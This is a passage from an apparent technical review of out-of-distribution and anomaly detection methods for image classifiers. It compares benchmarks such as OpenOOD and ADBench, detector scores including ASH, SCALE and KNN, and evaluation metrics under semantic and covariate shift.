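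This is stronger evidence than the correlations, because Vaze and colleagues changed the training and measured the effect. But it doesn't show that every open-set method is unnecessary. OpenHybrid, which estimates how common an image's features are in the training data, had a published result of 95.0% on CIFAR-10, above the improved baseline. Vaze and colleagues could not reproduce its results with their own training settings, which used far fewer passes through the data.

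They also repeated the comparison on their Semantic Shift Benchmark, where the largest logit beat ARPL by about four to five points on bird species but trailed it by about one point on ImageNet. The difficulty of the unknown classes depended much more on their similarity to the known ones than on their number. Choosing similar classes lowered AUROC on ImageNet by five to six points, while going from 1,000 to 10,000 randomly chosen classes lowered it by only about 0.6. This counts against the openness formula of Scheirer and colleagues, which depends only on the number of classes.

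Vaze and colleagues use calibration to explain the link between accuracy and detection. With unlimited data, the usual training loss would produce a perfectly calibrated classifier, so a classifier with fewer errors should also have more trustworthy probabilities. Low confidence would then be a better sign of an unknown class. This last step is weak, because good calibration on known classes does not guarantee low confidence on unknown ones.

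Wang and colleagues, who include Vaze and Han, later found that accuracy and OOD detection performance were positively correlated on small datasets but negatively correlated on large ones. They report the negative correlation in one sentence without a coefficient, so it is weaker evidence than the ImageNet experiment by Vaze and colleagues.

Their experiments on CIFAR-10 include clearer exceptions. With ordinary training, a longer schedule raised accuracy from 92.3% to 95.5% and the largest logit's AUROC on the OOD tests from 85.1% to 94.4%. With ARPL+CS, the settings that gave higher accuracy (93.0% instead of 91.0%) gave a lower AUROC (90.2% instead of 95.0%).

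Mixup had a similar effect. It raised the ordinary network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 slightly, to 95.8%, but lowered the largest logit's average on the OOD tests from 94.4% to 86.6%. The energy score's average fell by 11 points. On the open-set tests, both scores changed by less than half a point. These results are further evidence that augmentation doesn't help in general. Wang and colleagues, like Krumpl and colleagues, attribute the lower OOD results to Mixup's effect on the largest logits.

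The results may conflict because the networks became more accurate in different ways. Vaze and colleagues compared ResNets of different sizes. Krumpl and colleagues changed only the training of a ResNet-50 and found that many detectors got worse as accuracy rose. A larger network may learn features that separate new classes better, whereas a training technique can raise accuracy while removing the differences in logits that a detector relies on.

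Contaminated test images can put a better classifier at a disadvantage, so they could also contribute to a negative correlation on ImageNet. But contamination cannot be the whole explanation, because the 0.88 correlation comes from the original version of SSB-hard, which is heavily contaminated.

### Anomaly detection's own benchmarks

MVTec-AD leaves little room for further progress. In the first version of OpenOOD, PatchCore reached an AUROC of 98.0% on it and DRAEM reached 97.0%.

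Much other work on anomaly detection uses tables, in which each row might describe a bank transaction or a patient. In *ADBench*, Han, Hu and colleagues (2022) tested 30 algorithms on 57 such datasets. They made some of these from images or text, using pretrained networks to convert each item into a feature vector. For the image datasets, they treated one class as normal and a few images from the other classes as anomalies.

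Of the 30 algorithms, 14 were unsupervised, meaning they were trained without labels marking which rows were anomalous. None of the 14 was statistically better than the other 13. Deep SVDD did worse than simpler methods, which Han and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of training and tuning a deep network without labels. They ran every algorithm with its default settings, so careful tuning might have changed the ranking.

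They also generated four types of artificial anomaly to find out when each method works. KNN was best at detecting global anomalies, which lie far from all the normal data. The local outlier factor (LOF) was best at detecting local anomalies, which are unusual only compared with their neighbours. LOF compares the density of the data around a point with the density around its neighbours. It did poorly on anomalies that form a cluster of their own. Averaging over many datasets can hide such differences, much as averaging over near-OOD and far-OOD data can.

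With 1% of the anomalies labelled, most semi-supervised methods, which combine labelled and unlabelled data, beat the best unsupervised method. The median AUROC was 75.6% for semi-supervised methods and 60.8% for fully supervised ones. On the artificial local and global anomalies, however, most methods that used labels did worse than the best unsupervised method. Labels helped most with clustered anomalies, where a few examples represent the rest. Outlier exposure also depends on representative examples.

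More recent work largely agrees that no unsupervised method is clearly best on ADBench. *FlexTab* (2026), which presents a pretrained model for tables, again found that nearly all methods were statistically equivalent without labels. *Witnesses Explain Anomalies* (2026) compared 17 detectors on 47 ADBench datasets. Its own method did best, averaging 77.7%, but its average rank was only 5.6 out of 17. Isolation forest, an older method that looks for points that a few random splits can separate from the rest, was just behind at 76.2%. *How Far Can Untrained Neural Networks Go in Anomaly Detection?* (2026) likewise describes isolation forest, KNN and LOF as still competitive.

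*Rethinking Weak Supervision in Anomaly Detection* (2026) found that when some anomalies were labelled, general-purpose models pretrained on many tables usually beat specialized anomaly detectors. Their advantage grew with the number of labelled anomalies.

Ding, Klüttermann and colleagues (2026), in *MacrOData*, argue that ADBench itself is part of the reason why simple methods look so good. They examined DTE, a 2024 method inspired by diffusion models, which had beaten 23 other methods on ADBench, with KNN in second place. One version of DTE ranks points in exactly the same order as their average squared distance to their k nearest neighbours:

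A(x) = (1/k) Σ_i ‖x − x_(i)‖²

Here x_(i) is the i-th nearest training point, and a higher value means a more anomalous input. KNN uses only the distance to the k-th neighbour, so the two methods are almost the same. A third competitive method was trained on artificial data whose outliers were normal points with extra random spread. Ding and colleagues infer that most anomalies in ADBench are global ones that resemble random noise, which distance-based methods detect easily.

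KNN did worse in *Witnesses Explain Anomalies*, averaging 72.9%, possibly because some tests leave anomalies in the training data, where similar anomalies can become each other's nearest neighbours. When Han and colleagues duplicated the anomalies so that each appeared six times, the median AUROC of the unsupervised methods fell by 16%.

Ding and colleagues also object that some ADBench datasets are nearly duplicates, while others are so easy or so hard that they barely distinguish between methods. Their replacement has 2,446 datasets: 790 with real anomalies such as fraud or faults, 856 derived from classification data, and 800 artificial ones. On this larger collection, they did find statistically significant differences between methods, so the lack of a clear winner in ADBench may be partly due to its small size.

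Neither the tabular benchmarks nor OpenOOD tested whether OOD detectors can find anomalies. Han and colleagues name the softmax score, the energy score, the Mahalanobis score and OpenGAN as candidates for a future benchmark, but did not test them. The softmax score can't work with a single normal class, because it would give every input a probability of 100%.

Distance-based scores do not have this problem. OpenOOD's KNN uses the same rule on a classifier's features that anomaly detection had long used on tabular data, and in some comparisons it was among the best methods in both settings. This suggests that distance-based scores can transfer in either direction if the features are suitable. A fair test of logit-based scores would need data with several labelled normal classes as well as real anomalies, such as data from an inspection system that first identifies the product and then looks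 for defects.

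## How much detection has improved

OpenOOD v1.5 allows a fair measurement of progress since 2017, when Hendrycks and Gimpel's paper made the softmax score the field's baseline. In it, Zhang and colleagues ran that score and 19 other post-hoc methods on the same networks and test images. The table compares the AUROC, in percent, of the softmax score and the best post-hoc method for each group of OOD data.

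| ID data and network | Near-OOD, softmax | Near-OOD, best | Far-OOD, softmax | Far-OOD, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 88.0 | 90.6 (KNN) | 90.7 | 93.5 (ViM) |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 80.3 | 81.1 (largest logit) | 77.8 | 82.9 (relative Mahalanobis) |
| ImageNet-200, ResNet-18 | 83.3 | 83.7 (temperature scaling) | 90.1 | 93.9 (ASH) |
| ImageNet-1K, ResNet-50 | 76.0 | 78.2 (ASH) | 85.2 | 95.7 (ASH) |

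The largest gain is on far-OOD data with ImageNet-1K, where ASH reduced the share of ID and OOD pairs ranked in the wrong order from 14.8% to 4.3%. On near-OOD data with the same network, ASH reduced that share only from 24.0% to 21.8%.

The near-OOD gains look even smaller for any single method, since a different method came first on each benchmark. Temperature scaling, which dates from 2017, was the only one of the 19 methods that beat the softmax score on near-OOD data in all four cases, by between 0.1 and 1.1 points. On ImageNet-1K, 14 of the 18 methods with results beat the softmax score on far-OOD data, but only six did on near-OOD data.

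Contaminated test images may hide some progress. By the earlier estimate, a perfect detector would reach only about 79% on SSB-hard, which would limit its near-OOD average on ImageNet-1K to about 90%. ASH closed about a sixth of the gap between the softmax score's result and that limit. On far-OOD data, it closed more than two thirds of the gap to 100%.

### Rankings that reverse

ASH ranked first on ImageNet-1K but 16th of 20 on near-OOD data with CIFAR-10, where it scored 75.3%, almost 13 points below the softmax score. KNN ranked first on CIFAR-10 but 15th of 19 on ImageNet-1K.

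The ranking of methods changes even between ImageNet-200 and ImageNet-1K, which use the same OOD images. On near-OOD data, ASH was one point behind the softmax score with 200 classes and two points ahead with 1,000. This change may come from the network rather than the number of classes, because the smaller benchmark uses a ResNet-18 and the larger one a ResNet-50.

Methods that change how the network is trained show a similar pattern. On CIFAR-10, RotPred, which also trains the network to predict how far an image is rotated, reached 92.7% on near-OOD data, two points more than KNN. LogitNorm reached 92.3% on near-OOD data and 96.7% on far-OOD data. On ImageNet-1K, both trailed ASH by at least 1.6 points on near-OOD data and at least four points on far-OOD data.

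Zhang and colleagues conclude that training methods excel on small datasets, including CIFAR-100. That is too broad for near-OOD data, since RotPred scored 76.4% on CIFAR-100, almost four points below the softmax score. They suggest that these methods need larger networks or longer training to work on ImageNet. Their procedure gives this some support, because where a method had no official ImageNet-1K network, they took an ordinary one and trained it for only 30 more passes at a low learning rate. NPOS, which trains with artificial outliers, is an exception on ImageNet-200, where it scored slightly higher than ASH on far-OOD data (94.5% against 93.9%).

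Zhang and colleagues got the highest near-OOD result on ImageNet-1K, 82.2%, by training with AugMix, an augmentation method that blends several altered copies of each training image, and using ASH as the score. The same combination reached 96.1% on far-OOD data. Compared with the softmax score and ordinary training, AugMix alone raised the near-OOD result by 1.5 points, ASH alone by 2.1, and the two together by 6.1, so each seems to make the other more effective.

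But this was a single run, and the other five augmentation methods gave at most 79.8% with ASH. On ImageNet-200, AugMix with ASH reached 82.9%, slightly less than the softmax score reached with ordinary training. Another augmentation method, RegMixup, improved the softmax score's result there by 0.8 points and lowered ASH's by 3.0. A training technique can therefore look helpful or harmful depending on which score it is used with.

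### Why some scores fail on transformers

Transformers had no clear advantage over the ResNet-50 in detection. Zhang and colleagues had expected them to do better, since the two they tested classified about 81% of ImageNet images correctly, compared with 76% for the ResNet-50. ASH and ReAct did much worse on the transformers than on the ResNet-50, while the relative Mahalanobis score did much better.

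Kim, Yoon and Jin (2026), in *Anti-coherence Regularized Absolute Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trace one such failure to a single step in the calculation. They studied SCALE, a 2024 successor to ASH that keeps all the features h but multiplies them by exp(r), where

r = (sum of all features) / (sum of the features above a high percentile)

SCALE then computes the energy score as usual. The ratio r is lower when a few large features dominate, which is more common for OOD images, than when the features are more evenly spread. For example, if a network has four features and SCALE puts the two largest in the denominator, the features (4, 3, 2, 1) give r = 10/7, or 1.43, while (8, 1, 0.5, 0.5) give 10/9, or 1.11.

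This works on a ResNet because the last step before its classifier sets negative features to zero. In many transformers, some features are negative. If the first example becomes (4, −3, −2, 1), the features add up to zero, so r is zero even though their sizes haven't changed. Kim and colleagues first take the absolute value of each feature, which brings r back to 1.43.

They then subtract a penalty based on the features' contributions to the largest logit. Each contribution is a feature times its weight, and some are negative. The penalty is proportional to

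A = (size of negative contributions) / (size of all contributions)

which tends to be higher for OOD images. The table shows results on four of the ten ImageNet networks they tested. Each value is the average AUROC in percent over the five OOD datasets of the ImageNet-1K benchmark.

| Score | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | Swin-B | ConvNeXt-B | Average of ten networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 81.2 | 80.6 | 79.3 | 80.3 | 81.0 |
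| Energy | 83.7 | 72.1 | 64.2 | 57.6 | 73.9 |
| ReAct | 86.9 | 78.7 | 81.5 | 80.1 | 82.1 |
| ASH | 89.5 | 22.9 | 23.6 | 26.6 | 47.9 |
| SCALE | 90.2 | 68.3 | 63.6 | 64.3 | 71.3 |
| Kim and colleagues' method | 90.7 | 82.9 | 83.3 | 86.3 | 85.8 |

ASH fell far below chance on three of these networks. The energy score and the largest logit don't use such a ratio, yet both did worse than the softmax score on all seven networks with negative features, so the problem is wider than the one Kim and colleagues fixed.

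Taking absolute values brought SCALE back to about the level of the softmax score on those seven networks, though it was still slightly lower on four of them. With the penalty, Kim and colleagues' method beat the softmax score on all ten networks, by an average of about nine points on the three without negative features and three points on the other seven. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their method still performs worse than methods that measure distances between features.

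### Results since 2023

The OpenOOD leaderboard page, *A standardized benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023), ranks methods "and their combinations", so a high rank can come from a better-trained network as well as from a better detector. Papers that run several detectors on one network compare detectors more clearly, and the next table uses three such papers from 2026. It shows the average AUROC in percent over all of a benchmark's OOD datasets. Each row uses a single type of network.

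| ID data | Softmax | Best post-hoc method in version 1.5 | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.8 | 92.2 (KNN) | 93.2 (BBAS) |
| CIFAR-100 | 78.6 | 82.0 (relative Mahalanobis) | 84.5 (BBAS) |
| ImageNet-200 | 87.4 | 89.3 (ASH) | 89.7 (FOLD with ASH) |
| ImageNet-1K | 81.6 | 88.7 (ASH) | 90.7 (Kim and colleagues' method) |

In each case, the researchers who proposed the newer method also ran the test. On ImageNet-1K, the newer method scored two points higher than the best post-hoc result of 2023, which was seven points above the softmax score. Part of the two-point gain may come from differences between experiments. When Kim and colleagues ran a version of ASH themselves, it scored 89.5%, about one point below their own method. ASH with AugMix had already averaged 90.5% in 2023.

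The ImageNet-1K average combines two near-OOD datasets with three far-OOD ones. If Kim and colleagues' method scored between 96% and 98% on far-OOD data, its near-OOD score must be between about 80% and 83%. That would be higher than ASH's 78.2% and roughly equal to the score of AugMix and ASH together.

On CIFAR, the recent gains are almost entirely on far-OOD data. With CIFAR-10, BBAS, the box method of Yahiaoui and colleagues, scored 94.5% on far-OOD data, one point more than the best post-hoc method in version 1.5. Its near-OOD score was 90.7%, the same as KNN's. With CIFAR-100, it scored 88.0% on far-OOD data, five points above the earlier best, but only 77.5% on near-OOD data, below the softmax score.

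FOLD, the curvature score of Park and colleagues, comes closest to working everywhere. Combined with ReAct, it averaged 87.9% over the four benchmarks, compared with 84.4% for the softmax score and 86.3% for ReAct alone. On ImageNet-1K, though, no version of FOLD matched ASH. Plain FOLD averaged 87.2%, but this fell to 86.2% when its normalization setting was chosen automatically, no better than KNN or ReAct.

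As in older results, how well a method did in Kim and colleagues' comparison depended on the dataset. SCALE did well on the ImageNet ResNets, but on CIFAR-10 it averaged 86.2%, three percentage points below the softmax score. Their own method had the highest average AUROC on CIFAR-10, but several older methods beat it on CIFAR-100. They suspect this is because CIFAR-100 has too few images per class.

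*RankOOD* (2025), which trains a network using the ranking of the classes, has made more progress on near-OOD data. It reports an FPR@95 of 50.1% on SSB-hard and NINCO, compared with 60.2% for the energy score and 62.5% for ReAct. The paper gives TinyImageNet as the ID dataset, but its figures for the older methods match those for ImageNet-200. RankOOD's FPR@95 averages 36.7% over all five OOD datasets, slightly better than the 37.1% of FOLD with ASH, which needs no retraining.

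### A better detector or a better network

Changing the network can improve detection as much as changing the score. Park and colleagues tested several convolutional networks on ImageNet-1K. The softmax score averaged 88.1% on a RegNet, 6.5 points more than on the ResNet-50. With temperature scaling, one of the oldest detectors, the RegNet reached 90.8%, about the same as the newest detector, Kim and colleagues' method, on a ResNet-50.

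A stronger network does not necessarily help. Across Kim and colleagues' ten networks, including several large transformers, the softmax score ranged only from 79.0% to 83.8%. The comparison does not show why the RegNet did better. If a network's pretraining included pictures of the supposedly unfamiliar classes, for example, the test would overstate its ability to detect new ones.

The gains from better detectors and better networks don't simply add up either. On a ResNet-50, the best detector beat the softmax score by nine points. On the RegNet, temperature scaling, the best of the older scores that Park and colleagues report for it, beat the softmax score by less than three. Some of the errors a detector corrects on a weaker network may not occur on a better one.

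Krumpl and colleagues provide the most careful independent check, since they set out to compare existing detectors rather than introduce one. Across their 56 ResNet-50s and 21 detectors, the type of OOD data explained 34% of the variation in AUROC. The pairing of detector and training recipe explained 21%, far more than either the detector or the recipe did alone. When they left out near-OOD data, on which all the detectors did poorly, the pairing's share rose to 33%.

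Recent methods do better in the ranking by Krumpl and colleagues. SCALE had the best average rank over the 56 networks, at 5.2 out of 21, and ASH was also near the top, while the softmax score and temperature scaling ranked lower. But Krumpl and colleagues describe SCALE and ReAct as specialized for networks trained with the original recipe, and recommend KNN, Gram or the relative Mahalanobis score for networks trained with newer recipes.

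That advice needs some caution, because a stable method can still do poorly on a particular task. In version 1.5, Gram scored 61.7% on near-OOD data with an ordinary ResNet-50, 14 points below the softmax score, but Krumpl and colleagues found it to be one of the best detectors. Their test data probably explain much of the difference. Two of their four categories were near-OOD and far-OOD images, and the other two consisted of handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and artificial images. A detector that looks for unusual patterns in early layers has an advantage on those last two categories.

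### Why near-OOD detection has lagged behind

Zhang and colleagues suggest that progress on near-OOD data has been slower because the task is harder and because researchers have mostly designed and tested their methods on far-OOD data. Testing on far-OOD data is still common. *Activation Subspaces for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) calls iNaturalist, SUN, Places and Textures the standard setting for ImageNet, and *DAVIS* (2026) reports an average over these four and OpenImage-O. Older methods already average about 95% on such datasets, and neither list includes SSB-hard or NINCO.

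A researcher who tunes a method on these datasets can make near-OOD detection worse without noticing. Yahiaoui and colleagues show how this could happen. They started with features from the end of the network, then added features from earlier and earlier layers. The table gives the resulting AUROC in percent.

| Layers used by BBAS | CIFAR-10, near / far | CIFAR-100, near / far |
|---|---|---|
| Final features only | 90.0 / 92.5 | 79.6 / 83.5 |
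| Plus last layer of each block | 90.3 / 92.9 | 77.7 / 84.7 |
| Plus last two layers | 90.7 / 94.5 | 77.5 / 88.0 |
| Plus last three layers | 90.8 / 95.2 | 77.1 / 90.0 |
| Plus last four layers | 90.7 / 95.5 | 76.2 / 89.9 |

With CIFAR-100, far-OOD detection improved by more than six points, while near-OOD detection fell by more than three. This fits Wang and colleagues' finding that early layers respond very differently to house numbers but similarly to known and unknown CIFAR-10 classes. The best number of extra layers was three for far-OOD detection and zero for near-OOD detection.

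The experiment also shows that the choice of test data is only part of the explanation. Detecting near-OOD and far-OOD data relies on different information, so a method designed around near-OOD data would probably lose some performance on far-OOD data.

Tuning to one type of network is a good explanation for the results on transformers, where Kim and colleagues found the faulty step and showed that correcting it helps. It can't explain why ASH and SCALE do badly on CIFAR-10, because the ResNet-18 used there has no negative features. Differences between the datasets are a more likely cause. Both methods rely on the size of the features, and Park and colleagues found that feature length is informative on ImageNet but mostly noise on CIFAR-10.

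Researchers have begun to test more widely. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) covers all four standard benchmarks and adds two transformers. *TriScore* (2026) compares its method with 15 others on two convolutional networks and two transformers. Such tests make it harder for a method to score well if it works only on the network it was designed for.

### An optimistic and a sceptical reading

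The evidence that detection has improved comes mainly from ImageNet with a ResNet-50. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images, the softmax score also accepted 69% of OOD images. Their method accepted 39%, without retraining the network or using any training data. Krumpl and colleagues' ranking suggests that such improvements are not limited to one set of weights, and combining AugMix with ASH improved near-OOD detection by six points.

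The best evidence for the sceptical reading comes from *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026), which takes its OOD images from ImageNet's validation set, so detectors have few differences in source or processing to exploit. It tests 21 post-hoc detectors on eight classifiers, and the lowest FPR@95 of any combination was 64.4%. The classifier with the best results elsewhere, a large transformer called EVA02, had an average FPR@95 of 21.2% on other OOD datasets but 65.0% on this one.

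The ranking of the methods also changed again. Methods that reshape activations or weights, such as ASH and SCALE, did worst. SCALE's AUROC ranged from 46.7% to 80.4% depending on the classifier. Scores from the Mahalanobis family were the best or within 2.3 points of the best on every classifier, although the original Mahalanobis score had been close to chance on near-OOD data in version 1.5. Recent methods had already lost most of their lead over the softmax score on ImageNet-OOD, which also limits differences in appearance.

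The sceptical reading is stronger for new classes that look like the known ones, because two datasets built by different researchers support it and the near-OOD gains in version 1.5 were already small. The optimistic reading holds for images that differ plainly from the training data, at least on networks like the ResNet-50. Current detectors should therefore be better than the softmax score at catching a blocked camera or a misplaced object in a factory. A biologist looking for an unknown species among similar known ones has much less reason to expect an improvement, and would learn more from testing a few detectors on the actual classifier than from the published averages.

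## Known classes whose appearance has changed

In OpenOOD's standard tests, the images of known classes look much like the training images. A deployed camera also takes blurred, dark or snowy pictures of those classes, and a user may upload a drawing of one. Researchers disagree about what a detector should do with a blurred photo or a painting of a dog, so the same behavior can score well on one benchmark and badly on another.

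### Whether to flag a blurred dog

Sensory anomaly detection flags changes in appearance. PyTorch-OOD uses ImageNet-R as OOD data, so a detector scores better if it flags a painting of a dog. In full-spectrum detection, the detector must instead accept the painting. *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025), a review, assigns covariate shift to anomaly detection and semantic shift to OOD detection.

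Zhang and colleagues argue that a person would not call the blurred dog unknown, and they also have a practical reason for accepting it. When the detector flags an image, a system usually withholds the classifier's answer or at least marks it as unreliable. Training a classifier to recognize blurred dogs is therefore of little use if the detector flags them all.

The best reason to flag a known class whose appearance has changed is that the classifier may fail on it. Wang and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car whose vision system learned to recognize cars by day. At night the classes are the same, but the system will probably perform worse, and it should be able to detect this.

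*An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) gives the same reason for testing OpenOOD's post-hoc methods on covariate shifts. Its tests include adversarial images, which are altered to fool a classifier. An adversarial picture of a dog still shows a dog, but few users would want the system to trust the classifier's answer.

As with PyTorch-OOD's paintings, the better choice depends on whether the classifier still gets the image right.

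*Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) tries to identify the type of shift instead of giving a yes-or-no answer, because each type has different risks and remedies. For example, removing noise might help with a grainy photograph, but it would not help with a class the network has never seen.

### The full-spectrum benchmark

The full-spectrum versions of OpenOOD's ImageNet-200 and ImageNet-1K benchmarks add three sets of covariate-shifted images to the ID test data:

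- ImageNet-C contains ImageNet pictures with 15 types of corruption, such as noise and blur, at five levels of severity. The benchmark uses a random sample of 10,000 images spread evenly over the 75 combinations.
- ImageNet-R's 30,000 renditions cover 200 of the ImageNet classes.
- ImageNet-V2 contains about 10,000 new photographs of the ImageNet classes. They differ from the originals only in the slight bias that comes from collecting a new sample.

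For ImageNet-200, the benchmark uses only the images that show its 200 classes. The OOD datasets stay the same, so the difference between a method's standard and full-spectrum scores comes entirely from the added ID images.

On ImageNet-1K, most methods lost more than 10 points of near-OOD AUROC. MOS, which trains the classifier on a two-level hierarchy of classes, lost the least. The table shows four methods, all with a ResNet-50. The last column gives the AUROC for the shifted images alone, which can be calculated from the other two columns because the full-spectrum AUROC is an average over about 45,000 ordinary and 50,000 shifted images.

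| Method | Standard near-OOD | Full-spectrum near-OOD | Shifted images alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax score | 76.0% | 60.8% | About 47% |
| SHE | 73.8% | 61.2% | About 50% |
| GradNorm | 73.0% | 62.7% | About 53% |
| MOS | 72.9% | 66.2% | About 60% |

The softmax score therefore ranked a shifted image of a known class below an image of a new class slightly more often than above it. MOS did better, but it was three points behind the softmax score on the standard test.

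The far-OOD results fell too. The softmax score dropped from 85.2% to 72.3%, which implies about 61% for the shifted images alone.

Training on augmented images improved near-OOD detection. The best near-OOD result in the study was 69.7%, from a network trained with AugMix and scored with SHE. This was 8.5 points higher than SHE with ordinary training, whereas AugMix improved the softmax score's result by only 2.4 points. On far-OOD data, SHE scored 83% with and without AugMix. GradNorm did slightly better with ordinary training, at 83.5%, but every augmentation method made it worse.

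These scores count an accepted image as a success even if the classifier then gives it the wrong class. The ordinary network classified 54.35% of the combined ID images correctly. Since its accuracy on ordinary images was 76.2%, its accuracy on the shifted ones must have been about 35%. A perfect full-spectrum detector would accept all the ID images, including the almost two thirds of shifted ones that the network misclassifies. AugMix raised the combined accuracy only to 57.5%.

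The softmax method scored low because it ranked shifted images as unfamiliar, but the classifier probably got many of those images wrong, and a user might be glad to have them rejected. The benchmark shows that current detectors react to appearance, as Zhang and colleagues conclude, but a detector with a higher full-spectrum score would not necessarily make this network safer to use.

### When the unknown classes change too

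Full-spectrum tests change the appearance of known classes only, whereas fog would change the appearance of known and unknown classes alike. If a dog (known) is shown as a painting and a raccoon (unknown) as a clear photograph, a detector that reacts to appearance will tend to rank the dog as more unfamiliar than the raccoon.

*Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026) studies this second situation. Images arrive in small batches that mix known and unknown classes, and the same gradual shift, such as a change in the weather, affects both. On an ImageNet-based test, existing methods did worse under the shift, and the AUROC of those that rely on information about the training distribution fell to around 50%. This is probably because the shift moved all the test images away from the training data, so distance from that data no longer indicated which images showed an unknown class.

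The paper's own method adapts during use by tracking the direction that separates known from unknown images as conditions change. The paper reports that this reduces FPR@95 by about 40 percentage points on the shifted images and 19 on clean ones. The method should suit a camera on a car, which takes many images in the same weather. It is less useful for a service that receives single photographs from unrelated users, because one image gives little information about how conditions have changed.

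### Separating the two shifts at ImageNet scale

Wang and colleagues wanted to measure semantic and covariate shift separately because the usual ImageNet tests mix them. They distinguished attributes that determine an image's class, such as the shape of a bird's beak, from attributes that can vary without changing the class.

They used the Semantic Shift Benchmark for new classes, and ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R for changes in appearance. For a network trained on bird species, they used Waterbirds, a dataset of cut-out birds pasted onto new backgrounds.

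A detector scores higher on the covariate test when it flags the shifted images. With a ResNet-50, the energy score had an AUROC of 87.0% on ImageNet-R and 68.1% on ImageNet-C, compared with 80.5% and 64.6% for the softmax score. Lower figures are expected on ImageNet-C, since its mildest corruptions barely change the picture.

By the standards of full-spectrum detection, the energy score's lead is a fault. A detector that should accept paintings as readily as photographs would ideally score 50% here, because its scores wouldn't separate the two. Results from outlier exposure are ambiguous for the same reason. Training with outliers from YFCC15M lowered the largest logit's average AUROC on ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R from 77.3% to 73.1%, which could mean either that the detector got worse or that it became more tolerant. AUROC doesn't distinguish between the two, because it is calculated without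 checking the classifier's answers.

### Outlier-aware accuracy

Wang and colleagues propose outlier-aware accuracy (OAA) to reconcile the two goals. They want a classifier to label shifted images correctly where it can and a detector to catch the rest. For a threshold λ, the measure is

OAA(λ) = (accepted images with the correct class + rejected shifted images that the classifier gets wrong) / all test images

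Suppose the test has five ordinary and five blurred images, and the classifier correctly labels four of the ordinary images and three of the blurred ones. The table shows how the results depend on which images the detector rejects.

| Images rejected | Accepted with the correct class | Rejected, shifted and misclassified | OAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 0 | 70% |
| All five blurred images | 4 | 2 | 60% |
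| The two misclassified blurred images | 7 | 2 | 90% |
| Two correctly classified blurred images | 5 | 0 | 50% |

A detector that perfectly separates blurred images from ordinary ones has an AUROC of 100%, but using it to reject the blurred images is worse here than using no detector. The detectors in the last two rows can have the same AUROC, since each rejects two blurred images and no ordinary ones. Their OAA differs by 40 points because only one rejects the images the classifier gets wrong.

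Wang and colleagues compare methods by averaging OAA over many thresholds. With ordinary training, the softmax score came first at 0.661, followed by the largest logit at 0.658 and the energy score at 0.655. The order was reversed for average AUROC on covariate shift, where the softmax score had 75.5%, the largest logit 77.9% and the energy score 78.1%. The energy score was therefore better for detecting changed images, but not for deciding which of them to reject. However, the differences in OAA are very small, and the published averages have no error ranges.

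With outlier exposure using images from YFCC15M, the largest logit's average OAA was 0.611, compared with 0.658 for ordinary training. The lower AUROC under outlier exposure therefore did not reflect a useful tolerance of paintings and blur.

Like AUROC, average OAA includes thresholds that no user would choose. OAA at one threshold is more informative, and Wang and colleagues found that it peaks at an intermediate threshold. OAA also depends on the mix of images. If only one image in a hundred were blurred, a detector that handled every blurred image correctly could raise OAA by at most one percentage point.

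The formula also counts an ordinary image as an error whenever the classifier gets it wrong, even if the detector rejects it, as a user would presumably prefer. This is why the best possible OAA in the example is 90%.

### A human-centred evaluation

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective*, remove this exception. They want a detector to keep every image that the classifier labels as a person would and to reject every other image, whether its class is new, its appearance has changed, or the classifier has simply made a mistake. The dataset's label stands in for the person's judgment. Their measure is the detection error rate:

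DER(λ) = (rejected images that the classifier gets right + accepted images that it gets wrong) / all test images

Images of new classes always count as misclassified. In the example with ten images, rejecting all three misclassified images would give a DER of zero.

The threshold comes from training images that the classifier labels correctly, so developers can set it without any OOD images. DER99 uses the threshold that accepts 99% of these training images, and DER95 uses the one that accepts 95%.

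Zhu and colleagues show that the ranking of two detection methods can depend on whether misclassified images count as ID. On a ResNet-50, they compared the softmax score with GradNorm on four datasets of new classes. When all of ImageNet's validation images counted as ID, as is usual, the softmax score's FPR@95 was 27.5 points higher than GradNorm's. When only the correctly classified ones counted, it was 16.6 points lower. Misclassified images tend to have low softmax scores, so a threshold low enough to accept most of them also accepts many images of new classes.

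The study, which used 45 classifiers in total, then tested nine detection methods. Four of the eight test sets contained new classes. The other four were ImageNet's validation set, ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R. The table shows some average error rates in percent, with DER99 first and DER95 second.

| Score | VGG19 | ResNet-50 | SENet154 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 31.8 / 21.8 | 31.6 / 22.1 | 28.7 / 21.7 | 24.9 / 20.7 |
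| Energy | 34.1 / 21.3 | 39.6 / 25.0 | 36.7 / 28.5 | 22.3 / 20.3 |
| ReAct | 33.7 / 21.2 | 34.8 / 20.9 | 25.1 / 19.8 | 22.6 / 20.1 |
| Mahalanobis | 73.0 / 73.0 | 68.1 / 62.1 | 24.6 / 18.2 | 23.4 / 19.9 |
| ViM | 68.3 / 57.6 | 46.7 / 29.2 | 23.8 / 18.3 | 23.9 / 19.8 |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that no method consistently beats the softmax score by a large margin, and that the field may have overestimated its progress. The first conclusion holds in that no method wins everywhere. The Mahalanobis score, for example, is among the best on SENet154 and useless on VGG19. They also write that the softmax score is only slightly behind the best method on the networks where it doesn't win, but on SENet154 it trails ViM by almost five points in DER99.

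The ranking of methods also depends on the threshold. The softmax score has the lowest DER99 on VGG19 and ResNet-50, but ReAct has a lower DER95 than softmax on both. The stricter threshold, used for DER95, reduces error on new classes but raises it somewhat on ordinary images. For the softmax score on ResNet-50, it lowered the error on iNaturalist from 23.7% to 10.5% and raised the error on the validation set from 18.8% to 20.4%. A user who expects few new classes might prefer the looser threshold, even though its average error is higher.

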